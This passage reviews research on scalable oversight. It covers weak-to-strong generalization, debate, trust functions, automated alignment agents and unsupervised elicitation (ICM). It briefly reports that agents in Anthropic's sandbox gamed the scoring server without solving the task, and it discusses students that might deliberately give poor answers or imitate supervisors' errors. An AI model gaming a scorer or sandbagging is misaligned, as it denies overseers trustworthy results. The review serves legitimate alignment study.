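3. Discard the label if the student and the specialist disagree too much.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with narrower specialists.

PGR rose by more than 15% on ImageNet and by 14 to 17% on DomainNet. Choosing specialists this way improved the labels by about two-thirds as much as a perfect choice would have. The method seems suited to human oversight, since a doctor and a lawyer also know different things, but every picture in the experiment fell within some specialist's categories. Overseeing a superhuman model would also involve questions that no specialist can answer.

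### Help from the stronger model

The strong model can also help its supervisor produce better labels. Sang and colleagues had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write background notes on each SciQ question for a supervisor with 1.8 billion. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9% for the labels and from 82.6% to 84.8% for the student trained on them. When two copies of the larger model debated the answer instead, label accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.7% after three rounds, apparently because the small supervisor couldn't follow the arguments. In one case it answered correctly without the debate but wrongly after reading it.

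Lang, Huang and Li (*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) had more success with a larger supervisor that they trained to use debates. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each answer for three turns. The researchers then trained four copies of Qwen-7B on correct labels, giving each copy a different debate about every question, and used the average of the four copies' predictions as the weak label for Qwen-14B.

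| Training | SciQ accuracy | SciQ PGR | Preference accuracy | Preference PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0% | 0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 91.5% | 44.1% | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| Student, one supervisor with debate | 91.7% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| Student, four supervisors, same debate | 91.8% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| Student, four supervisors, different debates | 92.6% | 76.5% | 50.2% | 70.0% |
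| Ceiling | 93.4% | 100% | 50.8% | 100% |

On SciQ, PGR rose from 44% to 77%, but the supervisor and ceiling were only 3.4 points apart in accuracy, so the gain was just 1.1 points. Even on a test of 2,000 examples, scores near 92% have a standard error of about 0.6 points. A single debate added just 0.2 points over plain fine-tuning, so most of the gain came from combining four supervisors given different debates.

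The results on Anthropic's preference data, in yes-or-no form, mean even less. The supervisor did worse than guessing and the ceiling model did barely better than guessing, so a student with a PGR of 70% had still learned almost nothing.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a capability threshold. All the judges above the threshold were far stronger than a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Such a threshold would be consistent with the opposite results on SciQ, although the supervisors also differed in whether they had trained on debates.

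### Choosing which labels to use

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tries to predict which of the teacher's labels are already right, rather than improve them. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers train this network on a dataset with known answers, such as MMLU. They then apply it to other datasets and train the student only on the labels it rates highest.

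These results are averages over five multiple-choice datasets. The teacher is Qwen3-0.6B (52.6% accurate) and the student is Qwen3-8B. "Recovery" is the paper's own score, which uses the untrained student as its baseline. The PGRs are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% | 76% |
| Random selection of weak labels | 83.8% | 82% | 96% |
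| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 83.8% | 82% | 96% |
| Labels on which two teachers agreed | 82.9% | 71% | 93% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 84.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Same number of correct labels | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |

The trust function worked best of the filters. Across eight pairs of models, students trained with it were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels in five pairs and better in one. PGR barely separates the methods, because the untrained student already has a PGR of 76% and training on random weak labels raises that to 96%.

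The trust function also needs correct labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It could help where people can check some questions of a given kind but not others, which is close to the easy-to-hard setting. In mathematics, for example, the researchers trained it on MATH problems and used it to select solutions to a harder set of problems.

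*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by the same three researchers as the debate paper, uses the student's own answer when a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly, and the weak label otherwise. It beat six other training methods on all three datasets tested. The two papers share a student, a codebase and three datasets, and their ceilings are almost identical, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of supervisor matters. Each table cell gives PGR with plain fine-tuning, then with the 2023 confidence loss.

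| Supervisor of Qwen-14B | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46%, 61% | 4%, −11% | 21%, 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 45%, 59% | 18%, 33% | 21%, 21% |
| Qwen-7B | 44%, 41% | 51%, 56% | 30%, 17% |

On BoolQ, plain fine-tuning recovered from 4% to 51% of the gap. The confidence loss clearly helped in some settings and hurt in others. A new method with a PGR of 50% on BoolQ might therefore be excellent or no better than the simplest baseline, and a comparison made with one supervisor may not hold with another.

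### Nine agents and a scoring server

People devised and tested all these methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave both tasks to AI agents. They built a sandbox in which Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervises Qwen3-4B-Base on yes-or-no questions about chat responses, mathematics and code.

To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task. Three methods trained the student on all the weak labels, on only the high-confidence ones, and with unsupervised elicitation, which uses no outside labels. The fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best of the four methods reached a PGR of 0.23.

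Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five more days. Each could train models in its own workspace, read the others' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. The agents had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned their PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

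The comparison isn't quite even, since the people were tuning existing methods and the agents were free to invent new ones. How much direction the agents received also made a big difference. Each agent started from a deliberately vague idea, such as reweighting the data or using interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing also held them back, and they did better when they could run a small experiment before committing to a full one.

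One discovered method, EM Posterior, reached 0.78 by estimating when the supervisor was likely to be wrong:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which response is better. Use several wordings, and swap the order of the responses, to see how stable its preference is.
2. For each example, record the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varied, and whether the two models agree.
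3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor picks the wrong response on examples of each kind. The true answers are unknown, so the method looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor gave.
4. Combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability for each answer.
5. Train the student on these probabilities. Then repeat the estimate with the student's predictions, correct the labels again and train once more.

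Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B really is better and 40% of the time when A is. The new probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

so the student trains on a mild preference for A, against its supervisor's label. If those rates were 90% and 10%, the probability for A would drop to 21% and the supervisor would win. The method can correct labels only if the strong model has a useful opinion to begin with.

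Some of the other discoveries were much simpler. "MDL Curriculum" trains the student on the half of the examples that the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller training steps. It scored 0.68. One of the human baselines already trained on confident labels, and no human baseline scored above 0.23, so it is surprising that adding a second phase of training helped so much.

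### What repeated scoring does to a test set

Part of the improvement may come from how often the agents could check their scores. A test set gives a fair estimate of a method's accuracy if researchers use it once, after they finish designing the method. If they try many methods and keep the one with the best score, they favor methods that happen to suit that test set's questions.

Suppose 100 versions of a method are equally good, but their measured accuracy varies by luck with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. If the supervisor and the ceiling are ten points apart, this adds 0.25 to PGR, which is more than the human baseline.

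Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The same is true of the part drawn from unfamiliar datasets, since the agents received scores on that too. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

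### What carried over

A better test is to apply a finished method to data not used in the search. Wen and colleagues did this with two methods from the chat task. They allowed themselves to tune the settings for the new tasks but not to change the methods.

| Method found on chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

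The best method's results are hard to attribute to luck. Even its score on code was about twice the human baseline. The second method depends heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people find helpful. The best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have worked better.

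That explanation is plausible, since the method needs useful judgments from the strong model, but nobody has reported the follow-up experiment. The trial also provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97, because the team tested the one that scored 0.78, according to the full report. Anthropic's summary instead says that the team tried the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production.

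### Ten alignment failures

Wen and colleagues recommended that future agents work with several datasets at once and that researchers test the results on new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did both in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data.

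This experiment has no weak supervisor, so it is no longer a weak-to-strong experiment. The score measures how far a method moves the model from its untrained performance towards a perfect result. For each failure, the researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is only 32%, so an agent can't do well by mastering one benchmark and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

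The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, the improvement also appeared in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in longer conversations. Using varied benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods that agents optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

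These results are better than the April study's, but the standard was also easier. A method passed if it made a model behave better than it did without training, and the benchmarks covered failures that people already knew how to recognise. The transfer tests also used models of modest size. For example, the larger model in the deception test was 4.5 times the size of the smaller one, which had about 2 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues ran separate searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and again reduced all ten failures, but the agents in those searches optimised the larger models directly, so they did not test transfer from smaller models.

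The agents also beat 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got only one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say this biases the agents' figure upwards and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. In Anthropic's chart for deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

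In a final experiment, the researcher was weaker than the model it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours building training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's full training also has to cover far more than these ten failures.

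### When PGR is the target

The student in Wen and colleagues' experiment was never trained on the correct labels, but scores against those labels still determined which methods were kept. Burns and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when they checked their methods against ground truth. The correct labels can influence the result far more when nine agents can score their methods an unlimited number of times.

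A PGR of 0.97 still means that, for these two models and this test, some way of combining weak labels with the strong model's own knowledge performs almost as well as training on correct labels. The low scores of earlier methods therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of weak supervision on this task. But the agents needed hundreds of hours of feedback from an answer key to find that method, and overseers of a superhuman model would have no such key.

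Anthropic hopes to get around this by finding methods on tasks with known answers, then using them to train agents to judge work that nobody can score, such as whether a research project is well planned. The most relevant figure for this is a method's accuracy on its first use with a new task and a new model, before anyone has adjusted it using the answers. Wen and colleagues tuned the settings for the mathematics and code results and reported the best of several configurations for the Sonnet 4 trial, so neither quite provides that figure.

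## Eliciting knowledge with no labels, and what it is measured against

In unsupervised elicitation, the strong model labels its own training examples instead of learning from a weak supervisor, and researchers use correct labels only to score the result. One of the human baselines in Anthropic's sandbox worked this way. The method is attractive for oversight because the model can't learn mistakes from an overseer's labels. But it may still have learned many human mistakes from its pretraining text, and much of the later criticism is about that.

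### What a score is compared with

PGR can't measure progress here because there is no weak supervisor whose score could serve as its zero point. Researchers compare results with other reference points instead, so what a good score means depends on which one it beats.

The zero-shot baseline usually scores lowest. A method that beats it gets more out of the model than simply asking, but perhaps only because it shows the model what form the answer should take. Training on labels from people or from another model tends to come next. Beating this baseline matters most for oversight, since developers would otherwise train on those labels. Training on gold labels scores highest. If a method matches it, correct labels gave no further improvement, at least in the quantity the researchers used.

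### Finding labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM). Collin Burns, the first author of the original weak-to-strong paper, is one of the co-authors. ICM searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the pretrained model:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

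To calculate mutual predictability, researchers prompt the model with every labelled example except one and record the log probability it gives to the remaining example's label. They repeat this for every example and add up the results. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. At 60% each, it is −2.04.

Giving every example the same label can score well on mutual predictability, because a model that sees a long list of examples marked "true" will confidently predict another "true". The consistency rule prevents this by ruling out contradictory labels. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be marked "true" if their final answers differ, and response A can't be marked better than response B if B is marked better than A.

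Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two compare hacking unit tests (getting software to pass its checks by cheating) with writing correct code, again in both directions. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets favour good conduct in one pair and bad conduct in the other, which makes the labels hard to predict from each other. In the remaining two sets, the labels are equally easy to predict from each other, because one set is the reverse of the other. The model can choose between these two only because it already has a concept of harmlessness.

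Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. The search strongly favours unlabelled examples that share a question with labelled ones.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt, and give this one the label that the model finds most likely.
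4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If it falls, keep the change with probability e^(change ÷ *T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by five points at the start, but only about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This lets it move away from bad early labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

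The repair in step 4 is necessary because the score itself does little to discourage contradictions. A contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, since the formula counts it in both orders. When the weight α is 50, its usual starting value, the score falls by about as much if the probability of a single label drops from 90% to 86.5%.

### Matching gold labels

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, which had only been pretrained, on the labels ICM had found. On GSM8K, the models judged whether a solution was correct rather than writing one. On Alpaca, they judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

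| Labels used for training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot, approximate) | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |
| ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the two tasks that had them, and beat crowdworkers by 2.5 points on the third. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One co-author also replicated the findings with separate code on a Claude model.

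The result on Alpaca is a little less impressive than it sounds. Each test label is the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from only one person. A majority vote cancels out some individual quirks, so ICM predicted the majority vote better than training on single opinions did. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do.

A more direct test used a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, the same as with gold labels, which came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender.

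ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones the model readily uses to make sense of the examples. Wen and colleagues built a task to demonstrate this limit. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing.

### From labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's production data, trained a reward model on those pairs, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. They then trained a final reward model on the results. In the first version of the paper, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained against this final reward model won 60% of comparisons with one trained on human supervision. Another of Anthropic's production reward models judged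 the comparisons.

A revised version of the paper, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet, reports a tie on average. The unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The revised paper also compares reward models trained on 5,000 examples. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels produced slightly better results than Anthropic's human labels. With the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, they produced worse results, mainly because of two hard test sets on which most of the reward models scored close to chance. If human labels were already holding models back, one would expect ICM to do better than human labels with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman. They may be right, but this comparison doesn't yet support that prediction.

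### A cheaper way to get most of the gain

None of these comparisons includes a baseline in which the model is simply shown examples with random labels. Such examples can help even though their labels are meaningless, because they show what the questions look like and how to answer them. ICM starts from a few randomly labeled examples, so the comparisons don't show how much of its gain comes from this effect.

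Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined the method in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026). They tested simple methods on the same datasets and measured how much of the gap between the zero-shot baseline and gold labels each one closed.

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

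By the same measure, ICM's published accuracies come to about 96% on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

Bootstrapping here uses only one model, which labels some examples zero-shot. A few of those go into the prompt for labelling the next batch, and the new labels go into the following prompt. To enforce consistency on a mathematics problem, the researchers marked as true the solution the model rated most likely to be right and any others with the same answer, and marked the rest false. Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers made consistent in this way almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, without any search.

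The effect of random labels depended on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of prompting with gold labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels plateaued at about 61%, compared with 68% with gold labels.

Wen and colleagues had credited mutual predictability with most of ICM's success. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researcher who mentored the follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential, and another reader who was replicating the project found that consistency mattered much more. But bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones. The ablation shows that the compute-intensive search isn't needed to do well on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the underlying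 idea is wrong.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the correct answers, because it uses the gold labels to decide which answers to a question must receive the same label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. A model that marks London false because it recognizes it as a capital would have to mark the other three false too, whatever it knew about them. This could inflate ICM's 90.9%, and it also affects the simpler methods that enforce consistency.

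### Gold labels are a moving target

The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples per dataset, but GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used all the examples in both, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about ten percentage points. The low-compute methods improved less, and in most cases not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The team did not test ICM at this size.

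How close an unsupervised method comes to matching gold labels depends on how many labels it is compared against. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 70% after training on 2,000 gold labels and 80% after training on 30,000. An unsupervised method that scores 69% has closed 95% of the gap to the 2,000-label score, but only 63% of the gap to the 30,000-label score. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a small set of labels mostly draws out what the model already knows, while a large one also teaches it something new. If so, the small-set score is the fairer ceiling for a method meant only to elicit knowledge. The large-set score is more useful for deciding whether to pay for labels.

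The lower reference point can also change. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% zero-shot accuracy, compared with about 65% in the original paper, and 78% accuracy with gold labels, compared with 80%. They aren't sure why the results differ, but theirs leave only about three points between zero-shot and gold-label accuracy on the one task where the model was clearly better than people.

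### The failed reproduction

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM itself with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell gradually to 60%. They would have needed correct labels to know when to stop the search at its peak. The original authors confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble.

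The search was also slow. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end GPUs, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. ICM has to recheck every existing label each time it considers a new one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

The original authors don't seem to have published a reply. As of June 2026, none of Wen's forum comments addresses the failed runs, though Wen argues in one that unsupervised and weakly supervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

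ICM has apparently worked for at least one other group. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral judgements with four open models. Its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on a collection of everyday moral claims. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on questions of commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons.

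But Alizadeh and colleagues took their baselines from the original paper, so they have no comparison with random labels. Some or most of the gain may come from showing the model examples.

There is a further problem with one of their tests, which measures how often a model fails to affirm human rights for people of different identities. ICM cut the failure rate from about 12% to 4%, but a model that said "true" to every statement would presumably never fail, and mutual predictability rewards the shortcut of giving every statement the same label.

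### When something else is easier to find than the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats debate, bootstrapping and ICM as versions of one search for the behaviour that is most compressible and jointly predictable. It proves that, within a certain class of methods, a pretrained model's measure of simplicity is the best guide for learning from few labels. But what is simplest by that measure need not be true, because a consistent set of popular misconceptions may fit together just as well as the truth.

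The datasets in the first two studies hardly test this. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every question had a right answer, and nothing in the data was more noticeable than the truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these favorable conditions one at a time. Its team overlaps heavily with that of the January study.

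They tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and several kinds of probe. One probe, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which a claim and its denial get confident, opposite scores. They also tested an easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

**Misleading features.** The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem. When the researchers added a line saying that a professor believed one of the two answers, picked at random, most elicitation methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with strange punctuation and less than two with a change of tense, which suggests that methods lose more accuracy when the distraction is more noticeable to the model.

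The consistency rule can't help here. "The professor is right" labels exactly one solution in each pair as better, just as the truth does.

Natural data had the same problem. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Only probes that combined many directions avoided this, and they didn't help on another dataset, where the model had to identify sexually explicit comments and most methods tended to pick out toxic ones.

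**Lopsided data.** *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The training sets were 99% or 100% safe, to imitate the rarity of harmful behaviour. No method that learned from these sets had an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance). The easy-to-hard probe isn't trained on them, so the imbalance can't hurt it. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

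Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On mathematics, some probes did at least as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as when half were right, but they did worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected problems at both extremes.

The last dataset combined solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions on questions such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the political questions, which have no factual answer. The researchers measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% if the model treated both kinds of claim alike. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. Bootstrapping classified politically liberal answers as correct, and some probes had learned only to tell mathematics from politics.

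Combining several probes or adding some labelled easy examples to an unsupervised method sometimes helped, but nothing the team tried was reliable on all three problems.

### What each step contributed

The ICM paper established that a model's own labels can be nearly as useful as correct ones, which had looked unlikely. The January study made the standard for such a result much stricter, because a new method on these datasets now has to beat a prompt full of random labels, and then a bootstrapping procedure that runs in minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the original datasets and used similar settings, so readers can see how much the added complexity improves results. Readers can't see this in much of the weak-to-strong literature, since papers change the models, data and baselines together.

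The stress tests then gave researchers harder cases to work on once ordinary benchmarks had become too easy. They matter because if developers relied on unsupervised elicitation to catch AIs breaking the law in ways people would miss, they might not notice when it failed.

Developers could also fix only the benchmark. A reader of Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would add some training data about the latest known weakness and declare it solved. Someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that a technique would be worth using if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people. So far, one team has both built the tests and run the methods on them. A senior author on that team is from Anthropic, where most of ICM's authors also work.

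Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM on the new datasets or test any fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. This omission matters because even poor labels could help with some of these failures. If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and ignores the professor, training on its labels could favor the truth over the professor's opinion. Political statements would be harder, since human labels may be biased in the same direction as the misleading feature. Training the strong model on a weak supervisor's labels for both datasets would show whether bad labels are better than none, and the correct labels needed to score the experiment already exist.

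## Where the analogy differs from overseeing superhuman AI

In nearly all the weak-to-strong experiments, a small model stands in for human supervisors, and the student was pretrained on much of what people have written about the task. Burns and colleagues call the two resulting differences from overseeing superhuman AI imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. Both probably make weak supervision look more effective than it will be.

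### Students that can predict their supervisor

Models trained on human writing are likely to become very good at predicting what people will think and say. If people train such a model on their judgements, it might learn to answer as a person would instead of giving its own best answer. Theoretical work that Burns and colleagues cite calls a model that does this a human simulator.

Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of examples correctly, and the student knows all the right answers. Giving the right answers would match 70% of the labels. Training therefore favors the right answers if the student can predict the supervisor's labels only 60% of the time, but favors imitating the supervisor if it can predict them 95% of the time.

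Students in today's experiments had no special reason to learn about small models' mistakes in pretraining, and larger students copied fewer of them. That trend could reverse when the supervisors are people, whose mistakes a model may learn about in pretraining. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers as easy as possible to copy, by writing them into the questions, the gains almost vanished. More labels may not help either, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves for a simplified setting that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data, because the labels are biased.

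Human mistakes may be harder to imitate than this suggests. Annotators disagree, so a student can average out errors that only some of them make, but not the errors they share, which are also the ones it would learn to predict from human writing. Researchers could test this by pretraining a student on a large amount of its supervisor's writing, so that it can predict the supervisor about as well as future models will predict people.

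### Knowledge the student has already read

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had seen simple science questions like SciQ's during pretraining, at least in some form. If so, the weak labels may only have to elicit knowledge the student already has. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge, so a model would have to acquire it another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit.

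The student models in the image experiment avoid this problem because they had never seen category labels before AlexNet supervised them. But people can recognise a dog in a photograph, so the models' latent knowledge in this experiment is not superhuman.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Mathematics is common in pretraining data, science is less common, and graph puzzles are rare. They replaced some of the correct answers used for training with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Its performance on new graph puzzles suffered once half the answers were wrong, as did Llama's on new mathematics and science problems.

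Graph puzzles differ from mathematics in other ways too, so a second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a small Llama base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After further training on worked reasoning, it could learn from an answer key that was 70% wrong. Without the extra text, the same training on worked reasoning produced no meaningful improvement with such an answer key. The model's tolerance for bad supervision therefore depended on the text it had been trained on, as one would expect if leakage inflates the results.

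The extra text may have taught Llama general mathematical skill or shown it problems like those in the test, and only the second is leakage in the narrow sense. Yao and colleagues found that, across pretraining checkpoints, a linear probe's accuracy predicted weak-to-strong performance better than pretraining loss did. This suggests that the student needs a usable representation of the particular concept, but it leaves open whether that representation comes from general skill or from seeing similar problems.

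sevdeawesome, in *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, proposes training a weak supervisor from scratch on correct labels, then training a much larger model on its predictions. This would test whether a weak signal can teach a skill as well as draw one out. The review also argues that leakage may matter less for the first important use, automating alignment research. If the solutions lie within reach of human knowledge and people merely lack the time to find them, drawing out what humans have written could be enough. That is a reasonable hope for running experiments, but it doesn't extend to judging ideas that no person has had.

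### What the plan assumes

Burns and colleagues wanted to use weak-to-strong methods to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. That model would then help align much more capable ones. An appendix lists the plan's assumptions, three of which are directly relevant to the experiments.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" assumes that pretrained models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so won't deceive their trainers. A student with its own goals could give poor answers on purpose, but the paper's experiments include no such student. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of leakage. If superhuman skill comes from reinforcement learning, that training may also teach the model to pursue goals, and developers would then have no harmless pretrained model to elicit the skill from.

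The plan also requires that the concepts researchers elicit, such as honesty or whether code is safe, either remain reliable under optimisation or be useful with very little of it. At best, a developer could turn the concept into a reward model and train an assistant against it, while at worst people would have to question the model by hand.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" assumes that a moderately superhuman model will be enough, with a gap of perhaps 10,000-fold in effective computing power between the model and its human supervisors. That gap looks modest next to the ten-million-fold range in the paper's experiments, but nobody knows how to express a human supervisor's ability in units of computing power.

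### People as supervisors

Burns and colleagues asked other researchers to try experiments with human supervisors and tasks with written answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) did both in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They paid online workers to answer 1,000 everyday instructions, allowing one to two minutes for each, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers. Other workers then compared pairs of responses, with 30 to 60 seconds allowed per pair.

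The researchers used these comparisons in two ways. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favor the preferred responses. The other was their own method, iterative label refinement:

1. Split the human answers in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the instructions it didn't train on.
3. Ask a worker whether the model's answer is better than the human one, and replace the human answer if so. Limit the number of replacements per round.
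4. Train a fresh model on the improved set, then repeat.

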